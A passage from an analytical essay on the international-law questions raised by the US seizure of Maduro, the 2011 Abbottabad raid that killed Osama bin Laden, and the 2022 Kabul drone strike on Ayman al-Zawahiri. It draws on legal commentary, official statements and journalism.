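On 5 January he pleaded not guilty, told Judge Alvin Hellerstein that he had been kidnapped, and insisted that he was still president. His lawyer, Barry Pollack, said he would contest the legality of what he called a "military abduction" and claim head-of-state immunity. Hellerstein ruled on neither question at that hearing.

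The argument that abduction should bar a trial conflicts with Ker and Alvarez-Machain, which bind every federal court. Maduro's best precedent is United States v. Toscanino (1974), in which the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a court should give up jurisdiction over a defendant if American agents had kidnapped and tortured him. A year later the same court limited Toscanino to torture and similarly outrageous conduct, and the ruling may no longer be good law after Alvarez-Machain. The raid on Caracas killed dozens of people, but Toscanino was about cruelty to the defendant himself.

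Immunity is a more serious obstacle to prosecuting Maduro, and Eichmann could never have claimed it. The International Court of Justice held in 2002, in a case between Congo and Belgium, that a serving foreign minister, like a head of state, is immune from criminal proceedings in other countries' courts, even on charges of crimes against humanity. American courts, however, usually follow their own government's view of who is a head of state. Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama whom American troops captured after the invasion of 1989, lost his claim to immunity largely because the American government had never recognised him as head of state. The American government had refused to recognise Maduro as president since 2019.

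This immunity also belongs to the state, which can waive it, as Argentina gave up its claim to Eichmann in 1960. If the government that took over in Caracas waived it, the American court would have to decide whether a waiver is valid when the prosecuting state has just removed the waiving country's leader by force.

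## The raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan, 2011

Israel abducted Eichmann to try him, but the American commandos who flew into Pakistan in 2011 had permission to kill Osama bin Laden unless he surrendered, and they killed him within minutes of landing. No court had to decide whether it could try him after an unlawful seizure, so the arguments were about whether the commandos could lawfully shoot him and whether they could lawfully be in Pakistan. The United States had not asked for Pakistan's consent, although Pakistan was an ally that received billions of dollars in American aid.

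### The courier and the house

Bin Laden escaped from American forces in Afghanistan in late 2001. He stayed off the telephone and the internet, so the CIA searched for his couriers. According to the CIA's *Minutes and Years*, the agency knew one important courier only by an alias and took years to learn his real name. He was Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed, a Pakistani raised in Kuwait, and al-Qaeda called him Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Several prisoners had mentioned him, including some whom American interrogators had abused. American politicians still disagree about whether the abuse helped. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes official documents, notes that Senators Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin say one prisoner gave the vital information before his torture began.

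In 2010 an intercepted phone call placed Ahmed in Peshawar. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*, he then drove a white jeep with a rhinoceros on its spare-wheel cover and unwittingly led his pursuers to a compound in Abbottabad, a garrison town about 35 miles north of Islamabad. The compound was less than a mile from Pakistan's military academy.

The compound's outer wall was eighteen feet high, with barbed wire on top. The house had no phone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish. The registered owners had no obvious income, yet American officials valued the property at about $1 million. Surveillance showed a tall man who walked up and down behind the walls and never went out. Analysts called him "the pacer" but never got a clear view of his face.

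Estimates of the chance that the man in the house was bin Laden varied widely. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser and a former CIA analyst, told the president he was very confident. Admiral William McRaven, the raid's commander, recalled in a tenth-anniversary interview with CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, that Michael Leiter put the chance at 40 to 60 per cent. Leiter ran the National Counterterrorism Center and had reviewed the CIA's evidence at Obama's request. Michael Vickers, a senior Pentagon official, mentioned figures of 40, 60 and 95 per cent. They were all judging the same circumstantial evidence, and Obama treated the odds as even.

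### Bombs or a raid

Dawn, summarising a book by the journalist Peter Bergen, lists three alternatives to a commando raid: destroying the compound with a B-2 bomber, aiming an experimental small bomb at bin Laden alone, or inviting Pakistan into a joint operation. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, at first favoured the small bomb. Drawing on oral histories that the University of Virginia's Miller Center released in 2026, Perry writes in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid* that Gates had sat in the same Situation Room in 1980 while President Carter's team planned the disastrous attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran.

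In his memoir, which Ahmad (2020) quotes at length in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, Obama concedes that an air strike had a diplomatic advantage, because Pakistan's government could have pretended not to know who was responsible. But after a strike the Americans could not have proved that bin Laden had been there, and they would have had to explain why they had blown up a house deep inside Pakistan. Heavy bombing would also have endangered the neighbours. A raid could establish who the man was and give the commandos a chance to collect his papers.

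The raid was also the most intrusive of the unilateral options. All of them breached Pakistan's sovereignty, but the raid put soldiers on the ground about a mile from a police station and three or four miles from an infantry battalion. McRaven first proposed that if Pakistani forces surrounded the house, his men would hold out while diplomats negotiated. Obama rejected this because he did not want the men's fate to depend on a Pakistani government under intense public pressure. He accepted the risk of a battle with an allied army and told McRaven to be ready to fight his way out. McRaven arranged for aircraft and reinforcements to wait across the Afghan border.

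McRaven wanted a dark night, and his helicopters flew badly in hot air at Abbottabad's altitude. He thought that if they did not go in early May, they would have to wait about four months. Unknown to the planners, bin Laden had already agreed to move out by September because the courier and his brother were exhausted by the strain of hiding him. Waiting for cooler weather could easily have let him get away.

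Vice President Joe Biden opposed the raid. Gates came to support it after his own deputies argued for it, and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, called it a 51–49 decision. Obama approved it on 29 April.

### Why Washington did not tell Pakistan

The United States did not consider a joint operation with Pakistan for long. Time's *How It Went Down* links the end of that option to the arrest of Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor whom Pakistani police held on murder charges after a shooting in Lahore on 27 January 2011. But US distrust of Pakistan predated his arrest. According to The Tribune, Obama later wrote that it was an "open secret" that parts of the Pakistani military, and especially Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the intelligence service run by army officers, kept up links with the Taliban and perhaps with al-Qaeda.

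The house's location added to these suspicions, because American officials found it hard to believe that bin Laden could have lived beside the military academy for years without help. If somebody in the ISI was protecting him, that person might warn him of a request for his arrest before the police arrived.

Pakistan was evidently able to arrest wanted militants and was sometimes willing to. Its forces had captured several senior al-Qaeda men since 2001, including Abu Faraj al-Libi, who had lived in Abbottabad for a time. Early in 2011 they arrested Umar Patek, an Indonesian militant, in the same town. But the Americans doubted that Pakistan would arrest bin Laden, and they could not find out without risking the operation.

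### Forty minutes in Abbottabad

Two modified Black Hawk helicopters left Afghanistan late on 1 May with a team of US Navy commandos (SEALs) and reached the compound at half past midnight on 2 May, Pakistani time. One helicopter lost lift and struck the compound wall with its tail. The pilot kept it upright as it came down, nobody was seriously hurt, and the assault went ahead. McRaven had planned for the loss of a helicopter and sent in a spare.

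The SEALs killed the courier, his brother and his brother's wife, all three Pakistani citizens, and bin Laden's adult son Khalid. They shot bin Laden on the third floor nine minutes after the helicopters arrived, according to the CIA's timeline, and wounded one of his wives in the same attack.

McRaven had allowed thirty minutes on the ground because, in his experience, the other side begins to organise after that. But the SEALs found so many papers and computer files on the second floor that they were stuffing them into rubbish bags, and he let them stay longer. He recalls that they spent 48 minutes on the ground, while the CIA's timeline gives 40. Before leaving, they blew up the damaged helicopter. By then the Pakistanis had begun to react and were considering sending up fighters, but the Americans stopped to refuel inside Pakistan and reached Afghanistan safely just before three in the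 morning. The navy buried bin Laden at sea that day.

A senior intelligence official described the material seized in the raid as the largest collection ever taken from a senior terrorist, and the CIA has since released nearly 470,000 files from it. The agency's analysts concluded that bin Laden was still giving al-Qaeda strategic and tactical instructions. West Point researchers who studied a small first batch of his letters in 2012 placed more emphasis on his frustration with affiliates that ignored him.

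The Americans told Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, about the operation only when it was over. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned him before Obama's televised announcement, which came at 8.35 a.m. in Pakistan. According to Obama, Kayani asked the Americans to make the facts public as quickly as possible. President Asif Ali Zardari, whom Obama had expected to be angry, called bin Laden's death "very good news".

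### The American legal case

Attorney General Eric Holder defended the operation before a Senate committee on 4 May. Fox News quotes him as saying that it was lawful to target "an enemy commander in the field", and that the killing was an act of national self-defence. He compared it to the 1943 downing of the plane carrying Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Fifteen days later the State Department's legal adviser explained the reasoning in *The Lawfulness of the U.S. Operation Against Osama bin Laden* (Koh, 2011). Koh argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, so its leader, who had a "clear continuing operational role", was a lawful target without any trial. Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September. Koh added that bin Laden posed an imminent threat, which would support a claim of self-defence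 even if the United States were not at war with al-Qaeda. He also said that the team had tried hard to avoid harming civilians, at some risk to itself.

If one accepts that there was an armed conflict, Koh's case for treating bin Laden as a target is strong, because bin Laden plainly commanded an armed group. Koh's claim of an imminent threat is less convincing, partly because he supported it with papers that the SEALs found during the raid. The papers could confirm the American judgement afterwards, but it can't have been based on them.

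The comparison with Yamamoto helps to show whom soldiers may kill in war, but it does not address whether they may enter an ally's territory to do it, which is a large part of the problem. American pilots shot Yamamoto down over an island that Japanese forces occupied, during a war between the United States and Japan.

### Whether he could have surrendered

The administration damaged its credibility by changing its account of the raid in the first two days. Officials initially said that bin Laden had fought back and used a woman as a shield. On 3 May the White House spokesman, Jay Carney, withdrew the shield claim and confirmed that bin Laden had been unarmed. Michael Ratner, president of the Center for Constitutional Rights, argued that if bin Laden was unarmed, the SEALs should have captured him, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Experts Push for Details on Bin Laden Operation* (2011).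 Two UN human rights experts asked the United States to disclose whether the plan had allowed for capturing him.

Carney said the team had "authority to kill Osama bin Laden unless he offered to surrender", and had to accept an offer if it could do so safely. This follows from the law of war, which forbids soldiers to refuse a surrender but does not generally require them to invite one before they fire. Lederman (2011), in *The U.S. Perspective on the Legal Basis for the bin Laden Operation*, thinks Koh stated the rule as most governments understand it. Lederman, a law professor who had recently worked in the Justice Department, acknowledges that some scholars would also require capture whenever it is feasible. Under the stricter rules for police, the SEALs could have shot bin Laden only if they believed he was about to kill someone.

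The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected to the condition that accepting a surrender must be "feasible". In a passage quoted by The American Prospect, she argued that soldiers have no discretion once they know a surrender is genuine. Koh could reply that feasibility covers the moments when they are still trying to find out. But the exception can easily become too wide. Holder first told the senators that the team should obviously have accepted a surrender. After Senator Lindsey Graham prompted him with a warning about hidden bombs, Holder said there would have been a "good basis" for shooting bin Laden even if he had tried to give up. Wittes (2011) drew attention to the exchange in *This Sure Doesn't Sound Like Law Enforcement Standards*. Applied literally, Holder's second answer would mean that a man with a reputation for suicide attacks could never surrender.

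McRaven had reason to fear explosives. He had dealt with men in Iraq who slept in explosive vests, and he did not know whether the house was rigged. The witnesses describe a very short encounter in the dark, and none has described an offer to surrender. Amal, one of bin Laden's wives, told Pakistani investigators that he reached for his weapon when he heard the helicopters. Two of the SEALs have published accounts that differ on who fired the fatal shots and where bin Laden was standing. One of them, Matt Bissonnette, says the team afterwards found two guns in the room, neither with a round in the chamber.

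On that evidence, bin Laden had a right to surrender but very little time to do so. The team probably complied with the law of war as most governments read it, but the killing would be much harder to defend under police rules, because the SEALs shot an unarmed man in his bedroom. CTV News quoted an anonymous official who told Reuters that the raid had been "a kill operation", and the men may well have expected to kill him whatever their written orders were.

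### An ally that nobody asked

Koh said almost nothing about Pakistan. He repeated a sentence from a speech he gave in 2010, that a decision to target someone depends partly on the sovereignty of other states and on their willingness and ability to suppress the threat. He did not explain how that applied in Abbottabad. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, complained on the day his statement appeared that he had not addressed the fact that the raid took place on Pakistani soil.

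Lederman suggested that either Pakistan had secretly consented on condition that nobody admitted it, or the United States had relied on the "unwilling or unable" test because it feared a leak. Washington could not easily have announced either explanation without further damaging the alliance, which would explain the silence.

The second explanation turned out to be the official one. In 2015 Charlie Savage of the New York Times reported that a handful of government lawyers had cleared the raid in secret. Attorney General Holder defended the operation in the Senate, but he had played no part in the legal analysis because the national security adviser kept him out of the lawyers' discussions until 1 May, after they had finished. According to Eastern Mirror, Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote the memorandum on Pakistani sovereignty a few days before the raid.

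Lederman reconstructs the argument in Just Security's *Power Wars Symposium*. He treats the test as part of the requirement that self-defence be necessary. The raid would not have been necessary if Pakistan was ready to consent or to capture bin Laden itself. The Americans could find out only by asking, and the lawyers concluded that the risk of a leak excused them from asking. Lederman thinks this was reasonable if the fear of a leak was well founded, though he admits there was very little state practice on the point.

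This stretched the test considerably. Nobody had asked Pakistan to act, so it had not refused, and it had firm control of Abbottabad. Savage reports that the officials saw the nearby military academy as circumstantial evidence that the ISI was helping bin Laden. It was also evidence that Pakistan had plenty of soldiers at hand to arrest him. The American case therefore depended entirely on the prediction that Pakistan would be unwilling to act.

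Savage's sources describe a fear that the ISI "might have" sanctioned bin Laden's presence, which is weaker than the very strong grounds for suspecting collusion that Deeks requires. Even so, telling Pakistan carried a modest risk of a leak that could have let a man the officials had hunted for a decade escape, and it is hard to imagine any government in that position taking that risk. This explains their decision well, but as a legal rule it is open to the objection that Corea of Ceylon raised against Israel in 1960.

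The United States could have notified Pakistan of the raid without asking permission, which would have respected Pakistan a little more than saying nothing. In August 1998, when American cruise missiles crossed Pakistan on their way to bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan, an American general was with Pakistan's army chief to explain that the missiles were not Indian. But notice would have been riskier for the raid, because helicopters, unlike missiles, can be ambushed, and these had to fly for about an hour and a half in each direction.

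Savage also reports that the lawyers thought they had a "trump card" in the idea that a president could break international law when authorising a covert operation. Lederman rejects this on constitutional grounds, arguing that the UN Charter is a treaty and that the president has a duty to carry out treaties faithfully even if no court can make him. He finds no sign that the lawyers relied on the idea. The fact that they discussed it suggests they knew the self-defence argument might fail.

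### The dispute with Pakistan

The Security Council responded within a day, and more warmly than it had in 1960. On 2 May it issued a statement welcoming the news that bin Laden would "never again be able to perpetrate such acts of terrorism", as UN News' *Ban urges world to recall terrorism’s victims* (2011) reported. The Council did not rule on how the United States had achieved this, and Pakistan, unlike Argentina in 1960, never asked it to consider the method used.

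Pakistani officials gave conflicting accounts of their country's role in the raid. Soon after the announcement, an ISI official claimed that the raid had been a joint operation, according to a New York Times report quoted by emptywheel. Pakistan's high commissioner in London said that whatever had happened had happened "with our consent". On 3 May, however, the Foreign Ministry expressed deep concern at an "unauthorised unilateral action" and warned that the raid must not become a precedent, though it also welcomed bin Laden's death.

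Parliament was angrier, and after a closed session with the military leadership on 13 May, both houses adopted a resolution that condemned the raid as a violation of sovereignty and called for an independent inquiry. They also demanded an end to American drone strikes and threatened to close the supply route to NATO forces in Afghanistan. Senator John Kerry flew to Islamabad that week to ease tensions, and said that he had not come to apologise. Pakistan received nothing comparable to Golda Meir's apology to Argentina, but it returned the tail of the wrecked helicopter.

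The two armies then reduced their cooperation. Pakistan sent home most of the American military trainers in the country. In July the White House confirmed that it was withholding about $800 million in military aid, more than a third of that year's total. Relations worsened further in November, when American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post and Pakistan closed the supply route for seven months. The alliance survived in a more limited form, but because the quarrels overlapped, it is difficult to say how much of the damage the Abbottabad raid caused by itself.

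### The doctor and the vaccines

Before the raid, the CIA paid Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani government doctor, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. It hoped to confirm bin Laden's presence by obtaining DNA from the children in the compound, but the attempt apparently failed. Pakistani intelligence arrested Afridi three weeks after the raid, and The Guardian exposed the scheme in July 2011.

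In May 2012 a tribal court sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison for helping a militant group, which he denied doing. Its written judgment did not mention the CIA. A US Senate committee responded by voting to cut aid to Pakistan by $33 million, one million for each year of the sentence. A tribunal later took ten years off the term, but Pakistan refused to release him.

The ruse also affected people with no connection to bin Laden. Militants had long told parents that vaccination was a Western plot, and now they had a real example. In the summer of 2012 militant commanders banned polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan, linking the ban to drone strikes and accusing vaccinators of spying. That December gunmen killed nine vaccination workers within a few days. Pakistan recorded 58 polio cases in 2012, 93 in 2013 and 306 in 2014.

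The ruse did not cause all of that increase, because fighting and the displacement of families also stopped vaccinators from reaching children, and the ban was partly a protest against drones. The best evidence that the ruse itself had an effect comes from the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, who compared children born before and after the disclosure. Vaccination fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support, where one would expect the militants' propaganda to be most persuasive. They found declines for other childhood vaccines as well as polio, so the damage was probably wider than the polio figures suggest.

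Deans of US public health schools protested to Obama in January 2013 about the CIA's use of vaccination programmes as cover. The White House replied in May 2014 that the CIA had ordered its staff in August 2013 to stop the practice. The policy was sensible, but parents in Waziristan could not check whether the CIA was following it.

### The Abbottabad Commission

The inquiry that parliament had demanded began in the summer of 2011. Pakistan's government asked it to establish how bin Laden had come to live in the country, how the Americans had carried out the raid and which officials had failed. Javed Iqbal, a Supreme Court judge, led it, and the other members were a retired general, a former police chief and a diplomat. They interviewed more than two hundred people, including ministers, ISI officers and bin Laden's family, according to War on the Rocks' *Unpacking the Abbotabad Commission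 Report* (2013). The government suppressed their report, which was more than three hundred pages long, but Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013.

The commissioners condemned the raid in stronger language than Pakistan's diplomats had used. They called it an "act of war" and wrote that the United States had "acted like a criminal thug", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Pakistan failure to detect bin Laden condemned by report*. They considered the killing of bin Laden and three Pakistani citizens illegal. They also criticised the CIA's network inside the country and its use of the vaccination campaign.

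The Pakistani commissioners directed most of their criticism at their own country's institutions. Bin Laden had lived in Pakistan for about nine years, and in the Abbottabad house since August 2005. The courier and his brother had bought the land with false identity cards. They built a third storey without permission, paid no property tax and installed four electricity connections to disguise how many people lived there. Brookings' *Pakistan’s Osama bin Laden Report* quotes the commissioners' view that the failure of neighbours, police and spies to notice any of this "beggars belief".

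Each oddity was less strange on its own than it sounds. War on the Rocks points out that fewer than one in ten Pakistanis paid taxes and that false papers and irregular electricity were common. The ISI, the agency best placed to find bin Laden, had pushed the police out of counterterrorism work. Around 2005, about the time he moved into the house, the Americans stopped sending the ISI information about him, and it gave up looking.

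The commissioners blamed "culpable negligence and incompetence at almost all levels of government". They found no hard evidence that officials had protected bin Laden, but would not rule out "plausibly deniable" help from somebody outside the formal chain of command. Their conclusion was fair given the evidence they had, but it leaves the American fear of a leak unproved. The lawyers had relied on a suspicion that the Pakistani commissioners could neither confirm nor dismiss after a long investigation.

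The commissioners were also scathing about the government's handling of its grievance. Zaman (2013), in *Abbottabad raid*, reports their finding that nobody had asked the law ministry for an opinion on the American assault, and that the legal response was therefore "nonexistent". They dismissed the high commissioner's claim of consent as dishonest or absurd. They had consulted a specialist, Ahmer Bilal Soofi, and according to Dawn they wanted to know whether the UN-backed force in Afghanistan had any mandate to operate in Abbottabad. It did not, because its mandate covered only Afghanistan.

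A proper legal protest could have put Pakistan's position on record, as Argentina's note of 8 June 1960 did, and forced Washington to explain publicly why it had not asked for consent. But the generals and ministers making the protest would also have had to explain how bin Laden came to be living in Pakistan.

### Did Pakistan secretly agree?

In May 2015 the American reporter Seymour Hersh published a different version in the London Review of Books. He wrote that the ISI had captured bin Laden in 2006 and held him prisoner in Abbottabad with Saudi money. By his account, a former Pakistani intelligence officer sold the secret to the CIA in August 2010 for a share of the $25 million reward. The Americans then pressured Kayani and the head of the ISI, General Ahmed Shuja Pasha, who agreed to let the helicopters through and withdrew their guards. Hersh wrote that Obama was supposed to wait at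 least a week and then announce that a drone had killed bin Laden on the Afghan side of the border, but he announced the raid that night and humiliated the two generals.

Some of Hersh's account is plausible. It would explain why bin Laden was living in a garrison town, why the helicopters flew in so easily and why the ISI official spoke early on of a joint operation. Asad Durrani, who ran the ISI in the early 1990s, told Hersh that former colleagues had given him much the same story. The White House's first account was also false, which gave people good reason to doubt its later ones.

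Hersh's evidence is thin, however. He relied mainly on one unnamed retired American official, and Durrani had only heard the story from others. The Intercept (2015) checked the account against internal National Security Agency documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The courier rarely appeared in them, which counts slightly against the official version. But a secret budget request sent to Congress in 2012 listed the identification of the courier and the compound among the previous year's successes. That supports the official version, though not decisively, because the request was written to impress Congress.

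Bin Laden's own letters are harder to reconcile with Hersh's claim that he was a prisoner of the ISI. On 14 January 2011, after a row with the courier and his brother, he wrote them a formal letter thanking them for carrying the "heavy burden" of hiding him. By February he had agreed that others would take over and that he would move house. A prisoner would not have been negotiating this with his exhausted hosts. The CIA chose which letters to highlight, but the family's testimony to the Pakistani commissioners also describes a household in hiding. It places bin Laden in Swat and then Haripur in the years when Hersh says he was in the Hindu Kush mountains.

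The American participants also describe a plan that makes little sense if Pakistan had agreed to it. McRaven worked out in advance at which points he would turn back if Pakistani radar detected the helicopters. Mullen recalls telling Biden, while the team was still on its way out, that he had "47 troops illegally in a foreign country". Both men have an interest in the official story, and Mullen was half joking. Still, their accounts fit the letters and the family's testimony, while Hersh's can be true only if many people on both sides lied consistently for years. His central claim is very probably wrong, but whether anyone in the ISI knew where bin Laden was remains unresolved.

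If Hersh were right, the United States would not need the "unwilling or unable" test, but the validity of Pakistan's consent would still be doubtful. In his account, the Americans offered the generals secret personal payments and threatened to reveal that the generals were holding bin Laden. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if the other side obtained it by threatening the state's representative, and a state may disown its consent if the other side corrupted its representative to get it. Lawyers could reasonably apply the same principles to permission for a raid.

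The killing would be much harder to justify. Hersh writes that Kayani made it a condition of the deal, and that bin Laden was an invalid in Pakistani custody. A general cannot authorise foreign soldiers to refuse a prisoner's surrender, and the United States could not easily claim self-defence for shooting a man its ally already held.

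## The drone strike on Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul, 2022

Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon, took over al-Qaeda in June 2011, a few weeks after American commandos killed bin Laden. He had influenced bin Laden since the 1980s and was his deputy on 11 September 2001. As Chesney recounts in *On the Legality of the Strike That Killed Ayman Al-Zawahiri* (2022), Zawahiri urged bin Laden to attack the United States, the "Far Enemy", ahead of nearer targets such as Egypt and Israel. The United States offered a $25 million reward for Zawahiri and hunted him for almost twenty-one years. It found him in Kabul, a year after American troops had left the city, living under a government that the United States did not recognise.

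### The house in Sherpur

The Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda before the attacks of 2001, lost power in the American invasion that followed, and retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last foreign troops were leaving. The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022) gives the fullest account of how the Americans then found Zawahiri. American intelligence had known for several years of a network that it believed supported him, and after the withdrawal it watched for signs of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. In 2022 it learned that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved to a house in Kabul. The family took precautions to avoid being followed to him, but analysts gradually became confident that he was living there too, and in early April they told two of President Biden's senior advisers.

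The house was in Sherpur, a wealthy district where Western diplomats used to live, according to CBS News' *Taliban denies knowledge of al-Zawahiri's presence in Kabul*. Many Taliban leaders had since moved in. Associated Press' *Taliban claim they were unaware of al-Qaida leader in Afghanistan* (2022) reports that American officials linked the house to Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's deputy leader and interior minister. He heads the Haqqani network, a powerful, partly independent wing of the Taliban with old ties to al-Qaeda. The White House official told reporters that senior Haqqani figures knew Zawahiri was in Kabul.

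As far as the Americans could tell, Zawahiri never left the house, but he often stood on a balcony for long periods. They built up a "pattern of life", a record of who used which rooms, when people slept and who visited, so that they could predict where he would be. They also studied the building's construction, because they wanted to kill him with a missile without collapsing the house on his family. A separate team of analysts reviewed the evidence and tried to rule out the possibility that the man was someone else.

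On 1 July, in the White House Situation Room, advisers showed Biden a model of the house, and he questioned them about the light, the weather and the building materials. At a final meeting on 25 July he asked about the rooms behind the third-floor door and windows. Every adviser recommended the strike, whereas Obama's advisers had been divided over the Abbottabad raid. Biden approved the strike on condition that it kept the risk to civilians as low as possible.

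At 6.18 on the morning of 31 July, a drone fired two Hellfire missiles and killed Zawahiri on the balcony of a house in Kabul. American officials said that his family, who were elsewhere in the house, were unharmed and that they had no sign of other casualties. Haqqani men then kept people away from the house for hours and moved the family out. One official would not name the agency responsible, but another told ABC News (2022) that it was the CIA.

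Photographs showed a mangled balcony on a building that was otherwise intact, with no burn marks. In the Lieber Institute's *The al-Zawahiri Strike and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff infer that the Americans probably used the R9X, a version of the Hellfire missile with blades instead of an explosive warhead. The blades swing out just before impact and cut through an area about five feet across. The United States has not confirmed this or published the intelligence it used to identify the dead man. It had no body to examine, unlike after the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

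### Striking from over the horizon

American officials call this kind of attack an "over-the-horizon" strike. The attacker has no troops or bases in the target's country, so it flies an aircraft in from elsewhere. The Biden administration saw the operation as proof that the United States could still act in Afghanistan after leaving.

Distance makes such a strike harder because the aircraft spends much of its fuel on the journey. Schmitt and Biggerstaff give flight times of about 27 hours for the Reaper drone and 42 for the Gray Eagle, so a Reaper that needed six hours to reach Kabul and six to return would have about fifteen left to watch the house. Crews on the ground can relieve one another and are not in danger, so a commander can wait for the right moment.

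A state that launches a drone strike from outside the host state, without its consent, can still need a neighbour's consent to cross its airspace. Afghanistan is landlocked, so a drone from any American base must fly over at least one neighbouring country to reach it. Biden asked his advisers how the strike might affect later access by air. The United States did not disclose the drone's route, but in late August the Taliban's acting defence minister accused Pakistan of letting American drones through its airspace, which Pakistan denied.

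Good intelligence is the hardest requirement to meet without people on the ground. On 29 August 2021, with American troops still at Kabul airport, a drone crew mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber and killed ten civilians in the city, seven of them children. Two of the earlier attempts on Zawahiri killed 76 children and 29 adults, according to a count by the human rights group Reprieve that the law professor Adil Haque cites in Just Security's *Top Experts Raise Questions Regarding Legal Basis of Zawahiri Strike*. The 2022 strike succeeded after months of watching Zawahiri, who stayed in one place and came outside regularly. Schmitt and Biggerstaff call it a textbook example but warn that the same methods may not suit other operations.

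Zawahiri could not have surrendered to the drone over Sherpur, and any documents he kept stayed with the Haqqanis. In Abbottabad, the SEALs could have accepted a surrender, and they brought back bin Laden's papers.

### Who could have consented

No country recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government in 2022. Afghanistan still had sovereign rights, because sovereignty belongs to the state, and Afghanistan remained a state and a UN member whoever ran it. *The Unlawful U.S. Killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri* (Saul, 2022) argues that the strike violated Afghan sovereignty whether or not anyone recognised the Taliban.

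Recognition matters more to who could have given permission. The republic that the Taliban overthrew had consented to American operations for years, and its diplomats still held Afghanistan's seat at the UN, so an American lawyer might have argued that its permission survived. The U.S. government chose not to make that argument. Its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2022, sent to Congress after the strike, acknowledged that host-nation consent had been a basis for U.S. operations before the withdrawal, but stated that "in light of changed circumstances" the government no longer intended to rely on that consent. This was sensible, since the old president had fled and his government controlled no territory.

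That left the Taliban, who controlled the country. Craig Martin's critique in Just Security, *What Was the International Legal Basis for the Strike on al-Zawahiri?*, treats them as the effective government, whose consent would have counted. The Tinoco arbitration of 1923 supports this view. In that case, Britain relied on a contract and banknotes issued by a Costa Rican regime that it had never recognised. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that a regime in effective control of a country can bind that country even if other governments refuse to recognise the regime.

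The American position leads to the same conclusion. In the report to Congress, the government claimed a right of self-defence to the extent that "Afghanistan is unwilling or unable" to confront a threat from its territory. It could only have been judging the Taliban's willingness, and if the Taliban could refuse on Afghanistan's behalf, they should also have been able to consent.

The Taliban did not consent to the strike, at least in public. Chesney, a law dean at the University of Texas, thinks a Taliban faction may have tipped off the Americans about al-Zawahiri, who was a guest of the Haqqanis. Martin considers secret consent unlikely and notes that lawyers doubt whether it would be valid. A tip from a rival faction would not amount to consent, because an informer has no authority to permit a foreign strike.

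### Two accusations and one agreement

The Taliban's first statement came on 1 August, before Biden's televised announcement. According to Firstpost's *Taliban condemns US airstrike in Kabul, calls it 'violation of international law'* (2022), their spokesman confirmed that American drones had struck a house in Sherpur and called the attack "a clear violation of international principles and the Doha Agreement". He did not mention Zawahiri. The Americans replied that the Taliban had broken the same agreement by sheltering Zawahiri. Reuters' *Taliban violated Doha agreement by sheltering Zawahiri* (2022) quotes the White House spokesman John Kirby as saying "Not we believe, not we think" but "we know".

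The United States and the Taliban had signed the agreement in Qatar on 29 February 2020. The UN Security Council's *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020) contains the text, which the United States later circulated at the UN. The United States promised to withdraw all its forces within fourteen months, and the Taliban promised to stop anyone from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. The agreement calls the Taliban the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, their name for their government, but adds each time that the United States does not recognise it as a state.

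The Taliban's promises are in Part Two. They name al-Qaeda twice, but they do not simply ban its members from the country:

- The Taliban will not allow any individual or group, including al-Qaeda, to use Afghan soil to threaten American or allied security.
- They will "send a clear message" that people who pose such a threat "have no place in Afghanistan", and will tell their own members not to cooperate with them.
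- They will prevent such people from recruiting, training and raising money, and "will not host them".
- They will deal with asylum seekers in a way that keeps them from posing a threat, and will give no visas or passports to people who do pose one.

Each promise depends on whether the person is a threat, and the Taliban maintained that no threat to any country came from Afghan soil. That defence is weak in Zawahiri's case, because he led an organisation at war with the United States and, by the American account, kept making videos in the Sherpur house and calling for attacks. If senior Haqqani figures knew that he was there, the Taliban were hosting him in the ordinary sense of the word. Stephen Pomper, a former American official who also contributed to Just Security's discussion, asked what facts Washington could produce to prove its charge, and Washington has published very few.

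The Taliban's accusation rests on paragraph F of Part One, in which the United States and its allies undertake to refrain from "the threat or the use of force" against Afghanistan's territorial integrity or political independence. The wording follows Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and raises the same dispute over its meaning. An American lawyer could argue that killing one foreign guest threatened neither Afghanistan's territorial integrity nor its political independence, but an ordinary reader would take a promise not to use force to rule out a missile strike in the capital.

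The United States could also point out that the agreement's two parts are "interconnected", so a Taliban breach might release it from its own promises. The official who briefed reporters on 1 August went further, saying that the United States would protect its interests "pursuant to the terms of the agreement". The published text mentions enforcement mechanisms, but no clause lets either side respond to a breach with force. The American government classified some annexes on implementation and has never cited any of them as authority for the strike. Even if the agreement had collapsed, the UN Charter's ban on force would still have applied. Saul, a law professor at the University of Sydney, says that a state may not use military action to enforce a promise unless it is defending itself.

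### The Taliban's denial, and what the strike cost both sides

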